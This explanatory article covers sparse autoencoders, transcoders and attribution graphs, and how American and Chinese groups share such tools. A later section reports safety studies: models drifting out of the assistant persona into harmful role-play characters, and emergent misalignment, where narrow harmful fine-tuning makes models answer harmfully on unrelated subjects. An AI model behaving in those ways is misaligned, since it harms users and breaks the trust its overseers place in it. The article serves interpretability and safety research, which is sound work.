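# Open interpretability tools shared between American and Chinese AI researchers

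## Interpretability tools and what it means to release them

Interpretability research explains the behaviour of an AI model by examining its internal computation. Much of it concerns large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training sets such a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, through many small adjustments. Nobody writes the rules the model follows, and training doesn't produce an explanation of them.

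Researchers in the United States and China study these models with many of the same tools, and often study each other's models. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai can download a model from Meta, train analysis files on it and post them for anyone to use. A group in California can do the same with a model from Alibaba. Neither needs an agreement between the two governments. ("American" and "Chinese" describe the institution where people did the work, not an author's nationality.) The value of such an exchange depends on what people share when they "release" a tool, which is hard to judge without knowing how the tools work.

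### Why activations are hard to read

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 32 layers, each list has 4,096 entries. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can print these lists, but they will learn almost nothing from reading them.

Each number is the activation of one neuron, and it usually doesn't stand for a single concept such as French or anger. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that a neuron tends to fire for many different concepts, and that neurons are so often non-zero that it is hard to tell when one is "on". The likely cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a combination of neurons (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse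 Autoencoders*). Each concept is then a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a single coordinate reflects many concepts at once.

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) breaks the hypothesis into four claims. An activation is a sum of separate features. Each feature is a direction, and its magnitude gives the strength of the concept. Only a few features are present at any moment. There are more features than numbers in the activation. The last claim means that some features must overlap, since a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but the overlap does limited harm while few features are present together. The paper acknowledges that other researchers have found counterexamples, but keeps the hypothesis because it is useful.

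### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that people train to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract interpretable features from a one-layer language model. A year later the Fudan group behind Llama Scope was using a variant from OpenAI, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, had adapted from a 2013 idea by Makhzani and Frey. In slightly simplified notation, its encoder is

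z = TopK(ReLU(Ex + b))

and its decoder is

x̂ = Dz + c

where:

- x is the activation, a list of n numbers;
- E is the encoder matrix, with one row for each of the m features in the dictionary and n columns;
- b is a list of m offsets, one per feature;
- ReLU replaces every negative number with zero;
- TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero;
- z is the resulting list of m feature strengths, nearly all of them zero;
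- D is the decoder matrix, with n rows and m columns, each column being the direction of one feature;
- c is a list of n offsets;
- x̂ is the reconstruction, the SAE's approximation of x.

To train the SAE, researchers run a large body of text through the language model, collect the activations, and adjust E, b, D and c to reduce the reconstruction loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction.

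Earlier SAEs had no TopK step and used the loss L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises them. This penalty enforces sparsity. Shu and colleagues point out that without sparsity, the network could reproduce its input without disentangling anything. But the penalty also shrinks every feature strength towards zero, including the correct ones, and researchers have to find a good λ by trial and error. With TopK, they choose k instead. Gao and colleagues found that TopK also gave better reconstructions than the plain ReLU version at the same sparsity.

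Suppose the activation has 4,096 numbers and k is 50. The dictionary is eight times as wide as the activation, so m = 32,768, the smaller of the two widths in Llama Scope. The encoder computes 32,768 scores, one per feature, and TopK sets all but 50 of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each of the 50 matching columns of D, which are 4,096 numbers long, by its feature's strength, adds them up and adds c. The result is a list of 4,096 numbers close to the original activation. A person who wants to know what the model was representing at that point has 50 dictionary entries to look up, out of 32,768, and ideally most of them are meaningful.

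In large dictionaries, many features stop activating during training and never start again. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features went dead in this way when they took no precautions. They cut the figure to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features by changing the starting values and adding a second loss term for the dead features. Reconstruction also loses information. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with that dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

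Those figures are from 2024, but Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* that standard SAEs still recover features poorly when the features overlap or occur rarely. They prove, for a simple model of how features combine, that a one-pass encoder cannot in general compute the correct probability that a feature is present if its direction overlaps with another's. Their alternative infers each activation's features over several rounds, so that evidence for one feature can count against a competing one. On a standard test, it matched one set of published SAEs after training on about 6 million tokens of text, while the published set was trained on 8 billion.

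### Labels and steering

Each feature in a trained dictionary is a column of numbers without a label, so someone has to work out what it stands for. The usual procedure, which Hanna and colleagues describe, is to run the SAE over a large text collection, record where each feature activates, and look at the passages where it activates most strongly. It also helps to list the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. In an example from Shu and colleagues, the passage with the strongest activation is about heating starch in cooking pits and ovens, and the tokens made more likely include "food", "Foods" and "products". A person or another language model then writes the label.

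A label is a guess, and it is often too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every use of "stop" scored well on an automatic test, because the score depended mostly on catching the feature's real activations and very little on avoiding false alarms. Hanna and colleagues say that how best to grade labels is still an open question.

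Steering uses the dictionary in the other direction, to change what the model does. The formula, as given by the Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, Alibaba's set of SAEs for its own models, is

h' = h + αd

Here h is the activation (x in the earlier equations), d is the direction of the chosen feature, α is a number that sets the strength of the change, and h' is the altered activation. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it. The model then continues computing from h', with its weights unchanged.

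Researchers find the right feature either by searching the labels or by comparing two sets of texts, one that shows the target property and one that doesn't, and picking the features whose average activation differs most. When a model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt, the Qwen Team ranked the features active in the faulty answer and found a strong one for Chinese (number 6,159). After they suppressed it, the model answered in English.

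The people who built the tool chose this demonstration. Stanford researchers released a steering benchmark, AxBench, with the subtitle "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". Its features are on Neuronpedia, a website for looking up features, along with dozens of other releases.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what is present in a model at one point, but not how the model got there. To study that, researchers use a transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which takes in one list of numbers, x, and puts out another, y. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it is trained to predict y from x, with the loss ‖y − ŷ‖², where ŷ is its prediction. It therefore approximates a step of the computation, and its features can serve as the steps of an explanation.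 A per-layer transcoder covers one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder takes the input at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and every later one. Cross-layer transcoders give simpler explanations but are harder to train.

Once transcoders replace the MLPs, researchers can draw an attribution graph, a diagram that runs from the words of a prompt, through features, to the model's next token. The number on each arrow is the direct effect of one feature on another. Hanna and colleagues describe the method, which comes from Ameisen and others at Anthropic. For a given prompt, the researcher freezes the attention patterns (which govern how information moves between tokens) and the scaling steps. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of what came before it, so the researcher can calculate the direct effects exactly.

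The graph is exact only within the frozen model. Because the attention patterns are fixed, it often misses features that matter for attention. Wherever a transcoder's prediction is wrong, an "error node" makes up the difference. When much of the influence passes through error nodes, the graph may miss the important mechanism.

### The tools in the order a researcher uses them

Interpretability work starts with an open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the training data are public. A paid interface to a closed model is not enough. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) notes that commercial interfaces do not provide activations or gradients (the figures that show how a small change inside the model would alter its output). Open-weight models are published by Meta and OpenAI in the United States, Alibaba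 and DeepSeek in China, and Google DeepMind, the London-based laboratory of an American company. The company that trained a model decides what to publish and when to replace the model.

The next tool, TransformerLens, is a library for reading and editing a model's activations while the model runs. Neel Nanda created it, and Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson maintain it. Larson, a software engineer, became primary maintainer in February 2026 when Meyer needed to step back. Until then, contributors had to rewrite each new kind of model by hand inside the library, so it was slow to support new models. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a version that keeps a model's original code from Hugging Face, the website where most people share models, and wraps a common interface around it. This version covers 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, so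 a researcher can move an experiment from an American model to a Chinese one with little rewriting.

The other main library of this type, nnsight, comes from a team led from Northeastern University in Boston. In one example, three lines of code set three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to a high value, and the model's completion of "The truth is the" changes to "lie". With one extra setting, the same code runs on NDIF, a shared server that keeps very large models loaded, so users don't need a large machine of their own. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built it because 60.6% of the interpretability papers they surveyed from February 2023 onwards still examined small, weak models. They suspected this was partly because large models were too much trouble to run.

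Most people would use a third kind of library to train an SAE or load one that somebody else trained. One such library is SAELens, whose documentation credits Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. Its code is in a repository belonging to Decode Research, a small group in San Francisco. SAELens can load one of Google DeepMind's SAEs with a single command. Samuel Marks, Adam Karvonen and Aaron Mueller developed an alternative, dictionary_learning, which uses nnsight to fetch activations, according to a copy of its description on Ecosyste.ms. Marks and Mueller also co-wrote the nnsight paper.

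SAEs are usually released as a suite, a set covering many layers of one model or model family. Examples are Gemma Scope from Google DeepMind, Llama Scope from Fudan and Qwen-Scope from Alibaba. A suite needs little upkeep because it consists of finished files, but it takes a lot of computing to produce. Llama Scope has 256 SAEs at two widths. Multiplying out the dimensions of their matrices gives about 172 billion numbers, some twenty times as many as in the model they describe. Few university groups would want to repeat that work when they could download the results.

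Researchers can also use a feature browser without downloading anything. Neuronpedia, which former Apple engineer Johnny Lin created, lets them search more than 50 million features and similar directions, see their labels and the passages that activate them most strongly, and use a steering panel. It began as a game in which visitors wrote over 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, and turned to serving researchers in early 2024. According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*, Decode Research builds and operates the site under the fiscal sponsorship of Ashgro Inc. Its supporters include Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. The site includes the suites from Fudan and Alibaba as well as Google DeepMind's.

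Attribution-graph software depends on nearly all the tools described above. Michael Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer during Anthropic's fellowship programme. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced its release that May, with Decode Research as collaborator. Given a prompt such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", circuit-tracer computes and displays the attribution graph, and lets the user set a feature to a chosen value to test whether the explanation holds. Ready-made transcoders exist for Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's open model.

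The project's citation now points to a Decode Research repository, so one small American group is behind the browser, an SAE library and the graph software. But the build record on circuit-tracer's package page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, shows that version 0.5.0 on Python's public package index came from a fork under a different account.

### Four degrees of openness

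People call all of these tools "open", and the word covers at least four different things.

A team can publish a method, such as the Top-K rule, which fits on one line. Anyone who has read it can build an SAE with their own code, computing power and text. Releasing code saves others the engineering, but they still have to pay for training. Releasing weights, meaning the finished matrices E and D with their offsets, lets others label, steer and trace on the same day. Releasing the training data lets others repeat the training and check whether they get the same features.

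A team may release different parts of its work to different degrees. Gao and colleagues published their method, their code, and the weights of their SAEs for GPT-2 small, an old open model. For GPT-4 they offered only a viewer, so outsiders can look at the features but cannot run the SAE. The SAE's weights would have been of limited use anyway, because nobody outside OpenAI can obtain GPT-4's activations. A viewer is a service, like Neuronpedia or NDIF, and its operator can close it, whereas people who have downloaded a file can keep it even if the publisher withdraws it.

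Most SAE releases do not make their training data public. Llama Scope is an exception because the Fudan group used SlimPajama, a public text collection. A 2024 comparison by He and colleagues lists the data behind Gemma Scope and behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's large SAEs as proprietary.

*Qwen-Scope* shows what difference this makes. Alibaba released the weights of 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen models, and anyone can load them and repeat the steering experiment with feature 6,159. But Alibaba trained the SAEs on text from its in-house pretraining data and gives no further description of that text. If an outside researcher searches the dictionary for a feature tied to a sensitive topic and finds none, the model may have no such feature, or the SAE's training text may have mentioned the topic so rarely that the SAE never learned it, which is the weakness with rare features that Vafaii and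 colleagues describe. The researcher can't tell which from the weights alone. They can train a new SAE on the same Qwen model with text of their own choosing, since the model is also open, but then they are repeating the work that the release was meant to save.

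## Chinese work built on American models and methods

Unlike Alibaba, the group behind Llama Scope worked almost entirely from material that anyone could get, and most of it came from American companies.

The group, OpenMOSS, is part of Fudan's School of Computer Science. *Language-Model-SAEs* (2024), which describes the group's training software, lists its papers with their dates. In February 2024 the group applied SAEs to Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. It started work on the software in March, and in May it proposed a way to trace circuits (the chains of features that lead to an output) in models of commercial size. Llama Scope followed on 29 October, with contributions from other laboratories in Shanghai.

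Much of the software draws on American libraries. OpenMOSS modelled its training pipeline, including some of the settings, on an early version of SAELens. It reads activations with a fork of TransformerLens, a separate copy that the group can change. Both libraries were open, so the group did not need permission to use them this way.

### What went into Llama Scope

The model was the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The text came from SlimPajama, a dataset from the American chip company Cerebras. The group needed the model and text files themselves to produce the activations it trained on.

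The methods came from papers, among them Anthropic's early work on SAEs and OpenAI's on the Top-K rule. Google DeepMind contributed another way of deciding which features count as active, called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(u) = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here u is a feature's score and θ is a threshold. Top-K keeps the k highest-scoring features at every token, whether the token is a comma or a word with several meanings. JumpReLU keeps every feature whose score exceeds θ, so the number of active features can vary. The Fudan group trained its SAEs with Top-K and converted them to JumpReLU afterwards.

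Google DeepMind also provided the template for the release. Its Gemma Scope, released in summer 2024, covered every layer of two Gemma 2 models, including the attention and MLP blocks inside each layer. Researchers rarely know in advance where in a model a concept will appear, and a dictionary for every layer lets them look everywhere without training anything. Llama Scope provided the same coverage for a model from a different company.

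Finally, the Fudan group used GPT-4o, OpenAI's commercial model at the time, to label features and score how interpretable they were. GPT-4o was the only input the group never had a copy of.

### What the Fudan group added

Most of the group's work was training 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions and two widths (about 32,000 and 128,000 features). Three of the positions are the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream, which is the running total that each layer adds to and passes on. The group trained transcoders at the fourth position.

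Llama Scope also changed the Top-K rule to keep the k features that contribute most to the rebuilt activation, instead of the k with the greatest strength. When the decoder rebuilds an activation, feature i contributes its strength zᵢ multiplied by its direction dᵢ, so the length of the contribution is zᵢ‖dᵢ‖. Ranking by zᵢ alone works if all the directions have the same length. If they don't, a feature with strength 2 and a direction of length 3 ranks below one with strength 5 and a direction of length 1, even though it contributes more.

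The group's other change was to start training with a large k and gradually reduce it. Only the selected features affect the reconstruction, so only they are updated on a given token, and a poorly initialized feature may never be selected. Starting with a large k allowed many features to be updated.

Llama Scope's dictionaries have about 50 active features per token. Older SAEs, trained with the sparsity penalty λ, had about 150 and reconstructed the activation equally well or slightly worse. Researchers using Llama Scope therefore have about a third as many features to look up for each token.

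Roughly 10% of the features were uninterpretable, based on GPT-4o's assessment. Automatic graders can score overly broad labels too highly, however, as OpenAI's "stop" example showed. When the group compared its two dictionary widths, the wider dictionaries split some features into narrower ones, as expected, but also contained new features.

The most useful test for other researchers was probably the one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. The group had trained the dictionaries only on the base model, but they also worked on the instruction-tuned version. Most people use that version, and if the dictionaries had worked only on the base model, other researchers would have had to train a whole new set for it.

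The Fudan group put the files on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and also published its training code. On Neuronpedia, a site run by a small group in San Francisco, feature 70,532 of the wider dictionary for layer 17 has the label "symbols, legal terms, and directives related to software licensing and permissions". Meta trained the model in which this feature occurs, the Fudan group trained the dictionary, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini generated the label.

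The Fudan group later released Llama Scope R1, a set of SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Neuronpedia lists these SAEs too. The underlying model is itself part American and part Chinese, because the Chinese company DeepSeek made it by training Meta's Llama further on the output of its own reasoning model, R1.

### From features to attention

Llama Scope can show what an attention block outputs at a token, but not which earlier tokens the information came from. An attention block has several heads (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), and each head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information from the tokens with high weights. Researchers know what some heads do, such as induction heads, which predict "Potter" after "Harry" if the full name has already appeared. Most heads have no such obvious function. One attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them.

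Jermyn and colleagues, of Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that superposition might be responsible here too. They built an example in which five separate attention patterns shared two heads. The Fudan group had already met something similar in Othello-GPT. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, turned the idea into a tool called Lorsa, which replaces an attention block with thousands of very simple heads. Leaving out offsets, each one computes

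zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

where:

- xⱼ is the activation at token j;
- w is a list of numbers that picks out one direction of xⱼ, so w · xⱼ is a single number;
- Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j;
- the sum runs over all tokens up to and including i;
- zᵢ is the strength of the head at token i.

The head then adds zᵢ times one fixed direction to the block's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa has about 32,000 heads per layer and keeps the 128 strongest at each token. Training minimises the squared difference between Lorsa's output and the original attention block's. Lorsa is thus a transcoder for attention, with a Top-K rule like OpenAI's.

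One layer of Lorsa has 512 million parameters, compared with 64 million in the attention block it replaces. It would have far more if every head had its own parameters for computing the weights Aᵢⱼ, so heads share these in groups of 128. The researchers acknowledge that such a group looks very much like an ordinary attention head with a sparsity rule added, which raises the question of how far Lorsa really breaks attention into separate parts. They respond that heads in the same group often do related but distinct things, and that the shared parameters are not simply copies of those in the original heads. About a quarter of the units they found were spread over several of the original heads.

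When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Three more heads do the same for 62.

In a broader test, a language model graded how well Lorsa heads and SAE features could be explained. Lorsa did better in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. The test covered only Pythia-160M, a model about a fiftieth the size of Llama-3.1-8B, so it is weak evidence about the larger model. Pythia comes from EleutherAI, an American non-profit group, and Lorsa and the SAEs were again trained on SlimPajama text.

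In two papers later in 2025, OpenMOSS again took a method from Anthropic or OpenAI and worked on its weak points. In August the group traced many dead features to the outputs of attention blocks, which occupy only a small part of the space available to them. A feature that starts out pointing into the empty part has nothing to respond to, so the group proposed starting features in the occupied part. In September it used a crosscoder, a dictionary shared between several sets of activations, to follow how features develop during a model's training. Anthropic had introduced crosscoders the year before.

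By April 2026 the Fudan group had connected Lorsa to attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* had introduced these graphs on an 18-layer model, with frozen attention patterns. The Fudan group replaced the attention blocks as well as the MLPs, and called the result a complete replacement model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that visitors to Neuronpedia could now generate such graphs themselves. They demonstrated this with an example Anthropic had popularized, in which a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas.

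The new graphs can also help explain why a head attends to a particular token. A head scores two tokens by multiplying a list of numbers from one with a list from the other. If each list is a sum of contributions from features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one at each token, and the pairs that contribute most to the score explain it. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* displays these pairs beside the graph.

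One example of such a pair comes from a head in the Lorsa paper that predicts "you". Suppose a text contains "thank you" and "thank" later appears again. A feature for "the current token is 'thank'" at the new "thank" pairs with a feature for "the previous token was 'thank'" at the earlier "you". The head then attends to the earlier "you" and makes "you" more likely as the next word.

Anthropic had already published its own method for explaining attention patterns through pairs of features in July 2025, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). Neuronpedia credits Anthropic with the circuit tracing that the Fudan group extended. It is not clear whether the group also took the idea of explaining attention patterns this way from Anthropic or worked it out separately.

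The release has the name Llama Scope 2, but it contains no Llama. The group trained it on Qwen3-1.7B, from Alibaba.

### Qwen-Scope

On 30 April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released its own suite, Qwen-Scope, along with a technical report (Qwen, 2026). The method had changed little since 2024. The team trained Top-K SAEs, one for each layer, with k set to 50 or 100, and borrowed two measures from earlier work to keep training stable.

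One is OpenAI's extra loss for dead features. With this term, the total loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖²

where e = x − x̂ is the error that the active features leave behind, and ê is an attempt to reconstruct that error using only dead features. A feature that never wins a place among the top k still gets something to learn from, and may become useful enough to win one later. The Qwen Team reports that almost all of its SAEs finished training with a negligible number of dead features.

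The other measure is a filter that removes activations with extremely large values. Because the loss squares the error, an activation a hundred times larger than usual can count ten thousand times as much, and the SAE would use its capacity to fit a few outliers. In Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, these outliers mostly occur at the first token of a text. *Qwen-Scope* credits the filter to 2024 work by Marks and colleagues, which is probably the dictionary_learning library.

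The suite's 14 groups contain 544 individual SAEs, counting every layer. Based on their dimensions, these SAEs hold about 253 billion numbers, compared with 172 billion in Llama Scope. The difference is surprisingly small, given that one suite came from a university and the other from one of China's largest technology companies.

Llama Scope covers four positions in one model, while Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, but in seven models. Qwen-Scope therefore contains no transcoders, and researchers who want attribution graphs for these models have to get transcoders elsewhere. The largest dense model it covers has 27 billion parameters and 64 layers, and the SAEs for that model account for about 107 billion of the 253 billion SAE parameters. Training them requires first running the model over all of the training text. Two other models are mixtures of experts, which send each token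 through only a few of their many blocks. Alibaba trained SAEs for these two that are up to 64 times as wide as the activation.

Since the models are open, a university could have done all of that with enough computing power and enough people to keep the software running. The Fudan group was short of people to do that upkeep. In a notice on its training library, the group warns that the examples are out of date and that some functions for splitting work between machines are broken, which it attributes to its own "lack of bandwidth".

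Only Alibaba could have trained SAEs on its in-house pretraining text. Training on text similar to what the model learned from should give a dictionary with fewer gaps, but the Qwen Team's account doesn't compare these SAEs with ones trained on public text, so nobody outside the company knows how much the private text helped.

Alibaba also had uses for the features that a university group would be less likely to think of. Apart from trying them in its own safety work and model training, the Qwen Team used them to look for redundancy in benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Finding out directly whether a benchmark has more questions than it needs means running many models on every question. The Qwen Team instead runs one model and records which features are active at the end of each question. For a benchmark D of N questions, the set of features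 that it covers is

F(D) = F(x₁) ∪ F(x₂) ∪ … ∪ F(x_N)

where F(xᵢ) is the set of features active on question xᵢ. If a few questions already cover most of F(D), the rest add little. One of the paper's examples is a pair of problems from two well-known mathematics benchmarks. One asks what percentage of some spools of thread are blue and the other what percentage of some socks are red, so a model that can do one can presumably do the other. The method assumes that a feature corresponds to a small skill, which is a stronger claim than that it corresponds to a concept a person can name.

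Alibaba trained all but one of the SAE sets for its seven models on base versions. According to a *Qwen-Scope* model card, these SAEs will usually also work on versions that were trained further. The Fudan group had tested the same assumption on Llama. The card gives no measurements for Qwen, so users would need to test the assumption on their own model before relying on it.

### What the owners could have withheld

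American companies supplied much of what these suites needed, but they supplied it in different forms, and an owner's control depends on the form.

| Input | Source | Form | Control after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta | Weights | None over existing copies |
| SlimPajama | Cerebras | Dataset | None over existing copies |
| Top-K rule, loss for dead features | OpenAI | Paper and code | None |
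| JumpReLU, plan of Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Papers and an example to follow | None |
| Dictionary learning, circuit tracing | Anthropic | Papers | None |
| SAELens, TransformerLens | Independent developers | Code | None over existing copies |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Paid service | Full |

GPT-4o was the only input the researchers could have lost access to partway through the work. It was also one of the easiest to replace, because any capable language model can write labels, and people can too, though more slowly.

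Llama Scope would not exist if Meta had not released Llama, but there would probably have been a similar suite for another model. Alibaba had already published models of about the same size by October 2024, and the Fudan group used an Alibaba model for its second suite. The group's software also supports Ascend processors from the Chinese company Huawei, which reduces its dependence on American hardware.

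The effect of the published papers is harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't have to publish their methods, and without Top-K the Fudan group might have had to use SAEs that needed three times as many active features. But these ideas are simple enough that several people can have them at about the same time. He, Wang and colleagues cite three works from 2024 for the idea behind transcoders, approximating part of a model with a sparse computation, and one of them is the Fudan group's own paper from that May. If an American laboratory had kept transcoders secret, it would have delayed the Fudan group very little.

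## American work built on Chinese models and methods

American researchers also run experiments on Chinese models, download dictionaries that Chinese groups trained, and sometimes adopt their methods. The models are the easiest to trace, because researchers have to name the model they tested.

### Qwen as a test subject

A chatbot normally answers as a helpful assistant, but users can talk it into playing other characters, some of which behave badly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the assistant character inside the model and tested whether keeping the model in that character would prevent harm. They worked at Anthropic, Oxford and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They studied Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 27B.

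They told each model to play 275 characters, among them a ghost and a consultant, put the same 240 questions to every character, and averaged the activations. The Assistant Axis is the direction

v = a − r

where a is the average activation when the model answers as itself and r is the average over the characters it plays. An activation's position along v shows how assistant-like the model is at that moment. All three models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing. They drifted away from it in conversations about a user's emotional troubles or about the model's own nature.

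In one test, the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. It answered that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab had developed it in China. When they steered it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues changed the activation whenever it moved too far:

h' = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, v·h is the position along the axis, and τ is a threshold. If τ is 10 and the position is 4, the formula adds 6v and brings the position up to 10. If the position is 12, nothing changes. They call this "activation capping", although it sets a minimum. In Qwen they applied it to 8 of the 64 layers. The method cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering scores on tests of general ability. They picked the settings that did best on these same tests, so the figure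 may slightly overstate the effect.

The main way in which characters differed was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. The experiment didn't need Qwen in particular, but including it made it less likely that the result was a quirk of how one company trains its models.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Chicago, relied more heavily on Qwen. Emergent misalignment can occur when a finished model is trained further on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with security holes. The model may then start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Li, Dai and colleagues asked whether they could predict which subjects would be affected. Four of their six models were versions of Qwen, including one for programming. The others were Gemma 3 and Olmo 3.1, which comes from the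 Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

For each test prompt p they computed a distance in the original model, before the harmful training:

d(p) = 1 − cos(h(p), c)

where h(p) is the activation at the last token of the prompt, c is the average activation over the harmful training prompts, and cos measures how closely two directions agree. They then trained the model and had GPT-5.4 grade its answers for "evilness". Prompts close to the training data drew the worst answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. It was close to zero in the models without harmful training.

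That is a strong result, but probably not as strong as it looks. The plotted scores are averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the distance may be a poor guide to any single prompt. Each figure also comes from the layer that worked best, and GPT-5.4's grades correlated with a human's at only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues also disputed an earlier finding that models with emergent misalignment all share one internal direction for it. In Qwen, the directions from training on bad medical advice and on unpopular tastes in art and music were very similar (0.80 on a scale where 1 is identical). When the researchers rewrote the second dataset as programming exercises with the same content, the similarity fell to −0.12, so the format of the data apparently matters as much as its harmfulness.

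In a smaller study from Pakistan, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by how far each pushed the model towards misalignment, and the same three heads were in the top five every time. Restoring the top five heads to their original behaviour cut the rate of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance copy and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy. But they used only nine prompts for this test. All three datasets also consist of advice, and given what Li and colleagues found about format, a copy trained on insecure code might well depend on other heads.

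### Why researchers choose Qwen and DeepSeek

Researchers rarely explain why they chose a particular model. Li and colleagues say only that they wanted various sizes and several model families. Still, the advantages of the chosen models are fairly clear from the experiments.

Size is one reason American researchers build on Chinese models. A small university group can afford to train a 3-billion-parameter model three times. A family with many sizes also lets researchers check whether a finding changes with model size while keeping the developer the same.

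Related versions of a model are useful in a similar way. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model, R1. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The researchers trained a sparse network to approximate only the difference between the two models' MLPs. They traced the reasoning model's hesitation to 2.4% of the network's features. Without those features, its answers were shorter and often just as accurate. The experiment requires the weights from before and after DeepSeek's training.

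Chinese developers don't always publish both the base and assistant versions of a model. Lu and colleagues needed base versions to test whether the Assistant Axis existed before a model was trained as an assistant, and they ran that test only on Gemma and Llama.

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, when open models this capable were scarce. Its performance was comparable to that of OpenAI's o1, which outsiders could use only as a service. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the MIT licence lets anyone use R1 freely and build on it, although DeepSeek did not release the training data. The full model is very large, and the sample code in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) splits it across 16 processors. DeepSeek also published six smaller models trained on R1's output, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Four were based on Qwen and two on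 Llama.

American researchers also often use Chinese models simply because they need a good model with downloadable weights, and many of those are Chinese. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes how many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama and then developed their own open models, which by the end of 2025 seemed to have caught up with or passed those from the rest of the world.

Researchers in the same laboratories use some Chinese models for routine work that any capable model could do. Lu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether answers were harmful, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to play the user in some of the conversations. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 answers. Haseeb and Tahir also used a DeepSeek model as a judge.

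### Goodfire's dictionaries for R1

Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, started with American models. In January 2025 it released one SAE for a single layer of each of two Llama models (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Later that year it trained two SAEs on the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model, or for any model of that size.

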